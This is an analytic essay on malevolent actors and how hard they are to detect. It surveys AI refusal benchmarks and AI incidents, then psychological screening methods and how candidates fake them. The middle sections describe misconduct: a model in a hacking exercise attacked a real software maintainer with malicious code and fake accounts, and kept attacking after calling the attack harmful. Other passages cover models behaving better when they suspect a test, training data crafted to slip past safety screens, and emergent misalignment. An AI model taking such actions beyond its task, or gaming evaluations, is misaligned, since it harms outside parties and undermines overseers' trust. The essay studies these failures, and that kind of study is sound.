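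Some readers of the fanaticism essay think that personality and ideology both get too much of the blame for mass killing. One pointed to the Mongol conquests, which killed enormous numbers of people although the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. This reader thinks that just as many people would often have died without the ideology, and that the underlying cause is unequal power, as when European colonizers met peoples with much weaker weapons. The reader made an exception for Stalin's Great Purge, which was useless even to the regime.

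The reply was that an evenly matched struggle is often bloodier than a one-sided one, and that what happens next depends on the values of the stronger side. The evidence offered was that the period of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 was one of the most peaceful for wars between states and mass atrocities. That is a poor description of Central Africa, where the Rwandan genocide of 1994 killed at least half a million people and the wars in Congo killed many more. The reply is more convincing about suffering risks, because a conqueror who wants land or tribute has no reason to torture people who have already surrendered, whereas a sadist or a fanatic may.

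Institutions have the strongest support of the three explanations. Two studies with very different methods, one of modern leaders and one of medieval and early modern kings, found that rulers mattered when nobody could restrain them and hardly at all otherwise. Character therefore matters most in the situation that worries Althaus and Baumann, a ruler with no effective opposition. There is much less historical evidence that sadism, rather than ambition, paranoia or conviction, drove the worst killings.

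### Liberal states that support killers

The essay attributes less than 3 percent of deaths from mass violence to democracies, but democracies have also helped others to kill. After a failed coup in Indonesia in 1965, the army and allied militias killed at least half a million people they accused of being communists. The United States gave the army money, communications equipment and lists of party members, and Britain supported it with propaganda. Both countries did this despite having elections, independent courts and a free press.

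Defenders of the essay's view can reply that Indonesians organized and carried out the killing under military rule, and that many of them regarded communists as an evil to exterminate. This fits the claim that fanaticism and unchecked power are dangerous. Even assigning a million Indonesian deaths to democracies would raise their share by only 0.4 percentage points.

This reply is a better defence of the statistics than of liberal democracy as a safeguard. Elections and courts restrain a government mainly on behalf of people who can vote, sue or protest, and Indonesian villagers could do none of these things in Washington or London.

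## Evidence from present AI systems

If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse a cruel order, the order will meet resistance only if the AI refuses it. Developers have published rules about what their systems should refuse, and researchers have begun to test whether the systems follow them.

### What developers promise

In January 2026, Anthropic published a "constitution" describing the values it wants its Claude models to have. In a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and wants it to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways," even if Anthropic asks it to.

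OpenAI relies more on fixed limits. Its *Model Spec* (2025, since revised) rules out using its models for genocide, torture, forced labor, persecution or mass surveillance. Within these limits, a model follows a chain of command that puts OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the business that built the product, then the user's. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it does not want models to decide which instructions are good for society, because the company would then be settling moral questions for everyone.

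A model that judges legitimacy for itself might refuse a cruel order that nobody had foreseen, but it might also judge badly. Fixed limits are more predictable, but someone could seize power through steps that each look lawful and stay within those limits. Neither approach offers much protection against a malevolent person who controls the developer and can rewrite the rules.

The rules also do not cover every model. Anthropic told TIME that models it supplies to the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution."

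### Requests for power

Forethought points out that a leader planning a coup could ask an AI for strategic advice. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 American and Chinese models respond to people who want more power. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 percent of requests to take power from someone without gaining any, and 23.6 percent of requests for power grabs, in which the user gains what someone else loses. They refused 13.8 percent of power grabs against an individual and 41.3 percent of those against a whole society.

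The models therefore helped with most attempts to take power from a society, but many of those attempts may have been harmless. The requests did not specify any means, and taking power can be legitimate, as when an opposition politician wins an election. Some requests concerned fiction or academic life. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which might have changed the results in either direction.

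The differences between models are more worrying than the average refusal rate, because a would-be dictator needs only one capable model that complies. Models' refusal rates across the three kinds of request ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 percent. The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This could hinder a ruler who gave orders through AI deputies, if the deputies identified themselves as AI.

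The political scientist Andy Hall tested how AI models respond to authoritarian requests in *The Dictatorship Eval*. Some models refused when Hall asked directly, but all of them complied when he disguised the request. Hall later reported in *Free Systems trains Claude directly* that Anthropic had begun using the test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude's results had improved. Training on a test can raise the score without making a model more likely to refuse in other situations, so Hall wants future versions to include secret scenarios.

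Whether a model helps with a cruel aim also depends on how the request is framed. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research group FAR.AI, reports that leading models refuse virtually every direct request for help with a crime. But when asked to persuade someone of an extreme view, Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost always complied, while recent GPT and Claude models almost never did.

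### Refusals that protect rulers

A refusal can also help a ruler if the person refused is his opponent. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refused 75.4 percent of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In more than half of cases the models discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but this did not make them willing to help. A dictator who writes the laws rarely needs to break them, so an AI that mainly objects to rule-breaking would obstruct dissidents more than the dictator.

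Some refusals follow a government's priorities. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested ten models on political requests that were identical except for the country concerned. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China. They were especially likely to refuse to help people organize, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors tolerate much criticism but suppress collective action. The experiments cannot show whether regulation, training data or the developers' own caution caused the pattern.

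The problem may extend beyond Chinese models. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor describes a test by members of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The ten widely used models tested refused to write criticism of five repressive governments more than twice as often as criticism of five permissive ones.

### Attacking while calling it harmful

These tests measure how a model answers a request, but the model may behave differently during a long task. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.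 In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's notes to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But it continued to attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked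 in situations where they had called the attack harmful.

Nobody had ordered the attack, so the incident is not evidence that Mythos 5 would obey a cruel person. Mythos 5 also showed no sign of wanting the maintainer to suffer. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably trying to finish its task and used "motivated reasoning" to justify its approach. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. This looks like indifference, although a completely indifferent agent would not need an excuse. The finding means that a model's moral judgments in conversation are weak evidence of what it will do, including whether it would refuse a tyrant.

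The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
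| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate is not always reassuring. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same dispositions might have delivered one. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its rate may be weak evidence of how it would behave in the real world.

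### Maven and the number of human decisions

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, offers some evidence of how many people a modern military still needs to choose targets. The US military used Maven, an intelligence and targeting system made by the software company Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Abiri writes that the system included Claude, which the military used for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations.

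Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that decision could involve very little judgment. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. Even so, 125 officials working eight-hour shifts could have approved them all, with one official spending a full hour on each target. The campaign's speed therefore doesn't prove carelessness, but it suggests that a ruler would need the consent of only a small staff to select a very large number of targets. He would still need pilots, mechanics and many others to carry out the strikes.

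One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it is still unclear whether a person with more time would have stopped the strike.

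The dispute between Anthropic and the government shows that a developer's refusal may achieve little once a military depends on its product. In February the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. But the military kept using Claude in Iran, because it was too integrated into classified systems to remove quickly.

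### Emergent misalignment

An AI could also be dangerous without a cruel owner if training gave it malevolent dispositions. *What is malevolence?* raises the question of whether research on human malevolence could help prevent this.

The best-known evidence that training on a narrow task can make a model express malevolent views comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving programmers insecure code without telling them about the flaws. The examples contained nothing about violence or politics. Yet when the researchers asked the trained model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice. It did so in about 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions, whereas the original model never did.

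The effect disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The apparent intention to harm the user, rather than the bad code itself, therefore caused the effect. One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and that rewarding one malicious act makes it more likely to play a malicious character in general. This resembles the dark factor in people, since one kind of bad behavior goes along with others.

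The comparison is limited because most of the model's answers were still normal, and a model that sometimes talks like a villain need not have a lasting wish to make anyone suffer. But if such a model could act in the world, any harm it did would be just as bad for the victims even if it were only playing a part.

Screening training data may not prevent misalignment. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic instructed Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The result is mainly relevant to sabotage, because a malevolent employee with a capable AI could try the same thing. It does not show how often this would happen by accident, since the researchers asked for it.

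Good behavior can also spread from one task to another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Teaching a model the reasons for good conduct may work better than training it on examples, at least in these models.

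### Personality tests for AI

Researchers have also given language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure dark traits in people. In *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, Xingxuan Li and colleagues found that GPT-3 and several other early models scored above the human average on the dark triad.

Such scores are hard to interpret. Questionnaires are informative about people because psychologists have compared people's answers with their behavior, but those comparisons may not hold for AI systems. Some statements, such as "It is hard for me to see someone suffering," have no clear meaning for a system that may not feel anything. A model can also answer as a saint or a tyrant if asked, so its score may describe only the character it is playing.

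Models may also detect when they are being tested. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave language models a Big Five questionnaire and found that their answers became more socially desirable the more questions they were given at once. A malevolent politician could also fake answers to a questionnaire, but researchers can copy a model and observe it in thousands of situations, which makes the AISI experiments more informative than any questionnaire.

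### How training could favor spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, has studied how training might make an AI spiteful. Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton discuss the problem in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023).

Competition can reward spite when success depends on beating others. Suppose a developer trains AI agents in a game and keeps those that score highest compared with the average of their n rivals. An agent that gives up c points to make one rival lose h points changes its lead over that average by h/n − c. If it gives up one point to make a rival lose three, its lead grows by two points when it has one rival and by half a point when it has two. Its lead stays the same with three rivals and shrinks by 0.7 points with ten. The fewer the rivals, the more this selection favors spite. If the developer rewards each agent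 only for its own score, this advantage disappears, though a reputation for spite could still help in bargaining.

An AI might also learn spite from people, either by imitating vengeful writing or because human raters prefer answers that punish someone they dislike. Developers can make agents less likely to learn spite from competition by not rewarding them for their rivals' losses. They can test for spite from either source by giving a model chances to sacrifice some of its own reward to harm others, as economists do in experiments with students. An agent that learned spite in a game might not show it elsewhere, but emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to bad behavior in unrelated ones, is a reason not to count on that.

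## How well tests detect malevolent people

A test for screening candidates for powerful positions has to work on people who badly want to pass it. Most studies of dark traits use anonymous volunteers, who gain nothing by lying, so the studies show how well a test works under unusually easy conditions.

### Unaided judgment

The oldest method is to meet someone and form an impression. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen ruthlessness in Hitler's face but thought Hitler would keep his word. Althaus and Baumann quote Winston Churchill as later saying, "Poor Chamberlain believed he could trust Hitler," and adding, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin." President Truman also expected Stalin to honor agreements. The novelist H. G. Wells, who interviewed Stalin in 1934, wrote that he had never met a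 man more candid, fair and honest.

Some of this may have been diplomacy, since politicians praise allies they need. People also remember these misjudgments because of what happened later, so the stories don't show how often such impressions are wrong. Churchill misjudged one dictator, but he had correctly warned against Hitler for years.

Experiments have measured how accurately people do a simpler task, spotting a lie. Rassin, de Roos and van Dongen (2024), in *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad (SD4)*, cite research in which people judging lies from nonverbal behavior were right about 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Judging someone's character over years should be easier than judging one statement, but *What is malevolence?* points out that people with strong dark traits tend to conceal them, and that some report having fooled even their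 therapists.

### Questionnaires

On most questionnaires about dark traits, the answer that makes a good impression is obvious. *How much can people fake on the dark triad?* (Walker, Double and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments that told some participants to answer honestly and others to make themselves look good. Those trying to look good scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on psychopathy on average. The experiments on narcissism and Machiavellianism were too few to pool, and their results conflicted.

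Walker and MacCann (2024), in *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*, divided 834 students into groups. Some answered honestly, while others imagined that they were applying for a job they really wanted. On a psychopathy scale from 1 to 5, those who answered honestly averaged 1.87 and those who imagined applying for a job averaged 1.33. Most students were already near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to lower their scores. Someone with a true score of 4 could lower it much further, so the average change understates how much the most psychopathic people could fake.

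People do not hide every dark trait. The would-be applicants reported about as much grandiose narcissism as the students who answered honestly. They scored higher on one of the two Machiavellianism scales, probably because it includes statements about planning and hard work. PsyPost's *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* describes a similar pattern in another study. Faking therefore hides callousness better than vanity, although callousness matters more for the harm a powerful person might do.

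Real applicants exaggerate too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) summarizes three earlier reviews that compared job applicants with people who had nothing at stake. Applicants described themselves 0.30, 0.53 and 0.70 standard deviations more favorably. These reviews covered ordinary traits such as conscientiousness. Part of the gap may be genuine if conscientious people apply for more jobs.

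Faking can distort an employer's ranking of candidates because some people fake more, or more skillfully, than others. *The “g” in Faking* (Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues, 2018) suggests that faking well takes intelligence. This could explain why some reviews have found that faking does not spoil predictions of job performance, since intelligent people both fake well and work well. Martínez and Salgado, however, cite evidence that faking does make these predictions less accurate. A link between faking and intelligence would be a problem for detecting malevolence, because the malevolent people who beat the test would also be the most capable.

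Test designers can reduce faking in several ways. Warning applicants not to fake can reduce it by up to 50 percent, according to Feeney, Goffin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment*, but it can also annoy honest applicants and make their answers less useful. A forced-choice questionnaire makes people choose which of several equally flattering statements describes them best. In one study that Martínez and Salgado describe, faking raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations on a forced-choice test and 0.96 on an ordinary one. The method suits traits like diligence and sociability, because both are attractive. Testing for malevolence this way is much harder, because designers must match a statement like "I enjoy hurting people" with one that is equally unattractive but unrelated to malevolence.

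### The Psychopathy Checklist

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised relies less on what people say about themselves, because the rater also consults their records. This helps only if different raters reach similar scores. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* reports that agreement between raters is 0.86 to 0.94 under research conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

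Agreement can be far lower when the result matters. Some American states can confine sex offenders after their sentences end if a court finds them dangerous. In a study of such cases, agreement between experts hired by opposing sides was only 0.39. Prosecution experts gave the offenders an average of about 24 points out of 40, while defense experts gave the same people about 18. But *Predicting Institutional Violence* cites studies outside research settings in which agreement ranged from 0.45 to 0.92.

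Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues found that forensic experts tended to give higher risk scores when they thought they were working for the prosecution than when they thought they were working for the defense (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files and misled them about which side had hired them. Scores differed between the two groups by up to 0.85 standard deviations. Because the researchers decided which side each expert worked for, the difference cannot be explained by lawyers choosing experts who already tend to give high or low scores. The bias was stronger on the Psychopathy Checklist than on another test that left less to the expert's judgment.

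The checklist is least reliable on the traits most relevant to powerful people. Palo Alto University notes that raters agree less about charm, manipulation and lack of guilt than about impulsiveness and antisocial behavior. A self-controlled politician without a criminal record would score points mainly on the first three traits, and a rater hired by the politician's own party might rate them leniently.

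More training would help, but standardizing the raters might discard useful judgment. In one study, licensed clinicians varied more in their scores than graduate students, yet the clinicians' scores predicted future violence better. The clinicians had both interviewed the offenders and read their files, which may explain both differences.

### Reports from colleagues and former partners

Colleagues and former partners have seen how a person behaves outside a test. Connelly and Ones pooled ratings of 44,178 people in *An other perspective on personality* (2010) and found that ratings by others predicted job performance and academic achievement substantially better than self-ratings did.

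Observers' ratings of a person's dark traits agree moderately with the person's self-ratings. Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports*, pooled 24 studies and found correlations of 0.47 for psychopathy, 0.44 for narcissism and 0.41 for Machiavellianism. Agreement on psychopathy and Machiavellianism was higher when the observer knew the person well. Only one study had measured sadism, too few to pool.

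A correlation of 0.47 between self-ratings and observer ratings is respectable in personality research but poor for identifying extreme cases. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, someone whose self-rating for psychopathy is in the top 5 percent has only about a 22 percent chance of being in the top 5 percent by an observer's rating. The observer may be right, but an employer would have no way to know.

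Observers may also have reasons to give inaccurate ratings. Walker and MacCann asked some of their students to rate a friend instead of themselves. When these students imagined that the friend wanted a job, they lowered the friend's average psychopathy score from 1.73 to 1.22, about as much as students rating themselves lowered their own scores. A former partner may have a grudge, and a subordinate may be too frightened to say anything critical. Althaus and Baumann add that a malevolent candidate could have charmed, bribed or manipulated the observers.

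Security investigators partly get around this problem by finding witnesses the candidate did not choose, such as old neighbors and former spouses, and by checking their stories against records. This is slow and intrusive, but candidates have less control over what acquaintances from the past twenty years say than over their own answers on a test. The method works less well on someone who has spent those years planning to gain power.

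### Integrity tests

Employers use integrity tests to predict theft, lying and other misconduct. Rassin and colleagues examined whether the Short Dark Tetrad questionnaire could serve as one. They gave it to 751 people, who then tried 20 number puzzles and reported how many they had solved. Doing well gave them a chance of winning 10 euros. Seven of the puzzles had no solution, so anyone who claimed to have solved more than 13 was lying or badly mistaken.

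Seventy-four people did so. They scored higher than the others on all four traits, but the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.16, and Rassin and colleagues found no useful passing score. People with psychopathy scores of 27 to 31 (out of a possible 35) made up 5.4 percent of the liars and 0.9 percent of the others. A score in that range was therefore six times as common among liars, but only about four liars and six honest people had one. An employer who rejected everyone in that range would have turned away more honest people than liars and missed 70 of the 74 liars. Unlike job applicants, participants also had no reason to fake their answers to the questionnaire.

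Some police forces use covert tests instead. For example, an investigator might hand an officer a wallet full of cash and see whether all of it reaches the property office. Officers cannot easily fake such a test if they don't know it is happening. But a clever officer who knows that the force uses these tests can treat every opportunity as a possible trap and behave well until the potential gain justifies the risk. Covert tests also measure honesty about money better than they measure a wish to see others suffer. Staging a chance to torture someone would be indefensible, and the opportunities for minor cruelty that an employer could ethically stage might not tempt a person with larger ambitions.

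### The polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The examiner looks for stronger reactions to the relevant questions than to comparison questions. Estimates of its accuracy range from 77 to 95 percent. Someone who wants to pass can bite their tongue or do mental arithmetic during the comparison questions, which makes their reactions to the relevant questions look small. Aldrich Ames, an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while spying for Moscow.

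Even a fairly accurate polygraph is a poor screening tool when the people it is meant to find are rare. Suppose an agency has 10 spies among its 10,000 staff, and the test is right 90 percent of the time for both spies and loyal staff. It would correctly flag nine spies and wrongly flag 999 loyal staff.

Malevolence is also harder to ask about than espionage, because a malevolent person may sincerely deny being malevolent, whereas a spy knows whether he has passed on secrets. *What is malevolence?* describes the American cult leader Amy Carlson, who usually believed that she was a deity called Mother God. Twice she seems to have realized that she was an ordinary human, once in tears in front of her followers, but on most days even a perfect lie detector would have found her truthful because she believed what she said.

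### Brain scans and bodily reactions

Althaus and Baumann hope that scientists can develop tests of involuntary reactions. Researchers might show someone images of people in pain and measure signs of pleasure or a lack of distress. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain, and electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp within milliseconds, perhaps before the person can prepare a response. Cheaper methods measure how far the pupils widen, or how strongly a person blinks at a sudden noise while looking at an unpleasant picture.

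Many of the differences researchers have found between people with and without dark traits are small, so no single method of this kind is ready to be used to judge individuals. Neuroscience studies often have too few participants for reliable results, understandably, since an MRI machine costs between $0.3 million and $3 million. People can also spoil a brain scan by moving their head, or interfere with the measurements by letting their attention wander from the pictures they are shown. A muted reaction may also have an innocent cause, such as a surgeon being used to the sight of blood.

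Scientists would also need examples of dangerous people to calibrate the test. A scan calibrated on imprisoned psychopaths may detect impulsiveness and could miss a patient, self-controlled sadist. Althaus and Baumann say that researchers would have to correct for this problem, but to do so they would first need another way to find self-controlled sadists.

### Speech, writing and artificial intelligence

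In criteria-based content analysis, a trained rater judges whether a statement is true by checking it for features that are more common in real memories than in invented ones. Rassin and colleagues put the method's accuracy at about 70 percent at most, so a result that points to lying only roughly doubles the odds that the person lied.

An AI model could search everything a candidate had ever published for patterns that human raters miss. To learn those patterns, it would need writing by people whose malevolence was already known. If developers used questionnaire scores to identify these people, the model would reproduce the questionnaires' errors. Published writing can also conceal callousness, since politicians have speechwriters and anyone can have a chatbot remove a callous phrase. Private messages would be more revealing, but few people would agree to hand them over, and someone planning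 to take the test could write those carefully too.

So far, AI may be helping people who take tests more than people who give them. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT, all trying to fake a personality test for a job. The experiments also included two measures to detect faking, one based on implausible claims of virtue and the other on exaggerated claims of knowledge. ChatGPT faked with some success, but without coaching it did not consistently beat the humans. Coaching made it less likely to exaggerate its knowledge. Today's models are much more capable than those available at the time, so the results probably understate how well an applicant could now fake a test with AI.

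Researchers are also looking for signs of faking that do not depend on the answers. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2026) presents a statistical model that uses response times. The model may detect applicants who hesitate while working out the best answer, but applicants can rehearse until they answer at a natural pace.

### What it means to fail the test

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of them and clears 90 percent of everyone else. That is more accurate than most of the methods above are under pressure. The test catches 40 dangerous people and misses 10, but it also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 135 people it flags, about 30 percent, are dangerous.

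Now suppose that many of the 50 are skilled deceivers, so the test catches only 30 percent of them.

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people caught | 40 | 15 |
| Dangerous people missed | 10 | 35 |
| Harmless people wrongly flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Dangerous share of those flagged | 30% | 14% |
| Dangerous share of those cleared | 1.2% | 3.9% |

Without any test, 5 percent of the candidates would be dangerous. The weaker test lowers that share only to about 4 percent among those it clears, and it wrongly identifies 95 candidates as dangerous.

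Proponents reply that nobody has to reject a candidate because of one result. A flag from the stronger test raises the chance that a candidate is dangerous from 5 to 30 percent, which is a good reason to check their background more carefully. If a second, equally good test made its mistakes independently of the first, both tests would flag 32 dangerous people and 9 or 10 harmless ones, so about 77 percent of the people flagged by both would be dangerous.

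The reply is sound, but it depends on the tests failing independently. Charm that wins over an interviewer will often win over colleagues too, and intelligence helps candidates beat several kinds of test. The best combinations would use methods that fail for different reasons, such as a background investigation and a measure of involuntary reactions. Rejecting only candidates who fail both tests would also let more of the dangerous people through, 18 of the 50 in this example, even if nobody tried to cheat.

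### Selecting for better liars

Some people worry that screening would remove clumsy malevolent candidates and leave skilled ones with less competition. Suppose that 25 of the 50 dangerous candidates are clumsy and 25 are skilled at deception. The test catches 20 of the clumsy ones and none of the skilled ones, and wrongly flags the same 95 harmless people. Of the 885 candidates who remain, 30 are dangerous, so the dangerous share falls from 5 percent to 3.4 percent. But the skilled deceivers' share rises from 2.5 to 2.8 percent, because the test removed only their competitors.

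If an employer then chose at random from those who passed, screening would increase the expected harm if a skilled deceiver would do more than about six times as much damage as a clumsy one. That is possible for national leaders, since a patient and convincing tyrant can rise much further than a crude one. The threshold is this low mostly because the test also excludes harmless people. If it flagged none of them, the threshold would be about 39 times as much damage.

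A false sense of security could do more harm than this change in the pool. An organization that trusts its test may stop listening to complaints about people who passed, or give one of them powers it would otherwise have divided among several people. A skilled deceiver who passed could also cite the result as proof of good character.

### Manipulation-proof measures as a research aim

Althaus and Baumann argue that a reliable, widely trusted test could let people act together in a way that private suspicion cannot, because each would know that the others also knew the result. Many people suspected Hitler, Mao and Stalin early on, but speaking up was dangerous, and others could dismiss their warnings as slander. A test used this way would have to be much more accurate than one used only to decide whom to investigate, because a trusted test that cleared a tyrant would be worse than no test.

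Measures that are harder to game tend to be noisier, which is a general obstacle to developing a test for malevolence. A questionnaire can reliably record what someone wants to say, while an unguarded reaction also depends on mood, attention and chance. Researchers can reduce the noise by repeating a test, but repetition also lets people learn how it works.

A convincing trial would use participants who are trying to beat the test. Researchers could recruit people who admit to strong dark traits when their answers are anonymous, explain how the test works, and pay them well if they pass. Participants could be allowed to use AI and practice beforehand. The trial would also need to include decent people who wanted the money, to see how many of them failed. Experts who did not know who was paying for the assessment should score the results.

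Such a trial would need to be large. If 5 percent of participants were dangerous, a sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 of them. If the test detected 80 percent of those 50, its true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 69 to 91 percent. Even in a large trial, people who admit to dark traits in an anonymous survey may differ from those who have hidden them all their lives. To find out whether the test works on people who go on to rule, researchers would have to follow thousands of ambitious people for decades, without letting the test results influence who gained power.

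## Screening candidates for political office

No existing test can reliably identify a malevolent politician who wants to pass it, but several writers argue that candidates for high office should face some kind of screening anyway. They disagree about whether the state, the candidates, investigators or the parties should be responsible for it.

### What people have proposed

In *Psychopathy screening for public leadership*, Boddy (2016) reopened a debate that had divided psychopathy researchers. Boddy used historical and corporate examples to show that psychopathic leaders can impress people at first and then bring disaster, but did not test any screening method. An article on Medical Xpress (2021) called for psychopathy screening in politics, arguing that callous people are drawn to power while empathic people seldom want to dominate anyone. The Georgia Straight's *Psychopathic politicians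 can be exposed before their names get on the ballot* asked whether parties should test would-be leaders before nominating them, or whether legislators should require parties to do so.

A milder option is voluntary disclosure. Althaus and Baumann point out that candidates for very influential positions have an incentive to prove they can be trusted. If voters trusted a test, candidates with good results would publish them, and voters would start to wonder about those who didn't. But refusing to publish may do a candidate little harm. American presidential candidates had published their tax returns for about 40 years when Donald Trump declined to in 2016, and he still won the election.

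Investigators could also examine a candidate's past, as they do before granting a top-secret security clearance. American presidents need no such clearance, but the officers who would launch nuclear missiles on their orders undergo continual reliability checks. In 1973 one of those officers, Major Harold Hering, asked during training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from missile duty and later discharged him.

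Background checks work best on people whose colleagues do not yet fear them. Clare_Diane, a commenter on the EA Forum, adds that even then a narcissistic candidate may have devoted followers whose praise outweighs the complaints.

A norm against backing people with a record of cruelty would not require a test. In August 1932, Nazi stormtroopers in the village of Potempa beat an unemployed communist to death in front of his mother. When a court sentenced five of them to death, Hitler sent them a telegram of support. Five months later, conservative politicians helped make him chancellor because they thought they could control him. Even a trusted test might not have helped, because the evidence was already in the newspapers and the people who could have stopped Hitler chose to overlook it.

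Such norms are difficult to maintain because a party that rejects ruthless candidates may lose to one that accepts them. A law can bind all parties. Since 2023, Mexico's constitution has barred people from running for office if they have a final conviction for domestic violence, a sexual offense or certain other violent crimes. This rule relies on convictions, so nobody has to judge a candidate's personality, but it misses cruel people who have not been convicted.

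### Precedents

Several states have examined candidates or incoming officials, though none has specifically tested them for malevolence.

| System | Who examines | What can disqualify | Who has been excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Athens | The Council and citizen juries | Lack of citizenship, mistreatment of parents, avoiding military service, hostility to democracy | Several officials, including a general |
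| Indonesia, presidential elections | Doctors and psychologists at an army hospital | Serious physical or mental illness, including personality disorders | A former president, on health grounds |
| Indonesia, local elections | Doctors, psychologists and the narcotics agency | Similar conditions, and drug abuse | A district candidate, later reinstated |
| Iran, presidential elections | The Guardian Council, made up of clerics and jurists | Insufficient piety, trustworthiness or belief in the Islamic Republic | Most people who register |

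Athens filled most offices by lot, so it needed a way to reject unsuitable people before they took office. In an examination called the *dokimasia*, officials asked a future archon (one of the city's chief magistrates) about his ancestry, his family tombs, his military service and how he treated his parents, then invited any citizen to accuse him. In one surviving speech, the accuser claims that a man chosen for the Council had robbed elderly country people during a civil war, and that his mother had not trusted him to bury her.

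The procedure resembled a background check carried out in public, and it also let people pursue political grudges. Someone rejected for an office could still gain power by other means. The Athenians rejected Theramenes, who had been elected general, because they doubted his loyalty to democracy. About a year later he was one of the Thirty Tyrants, who killed some 1,500 people. He was among the more moderate of them, and the others eventually had him executed.

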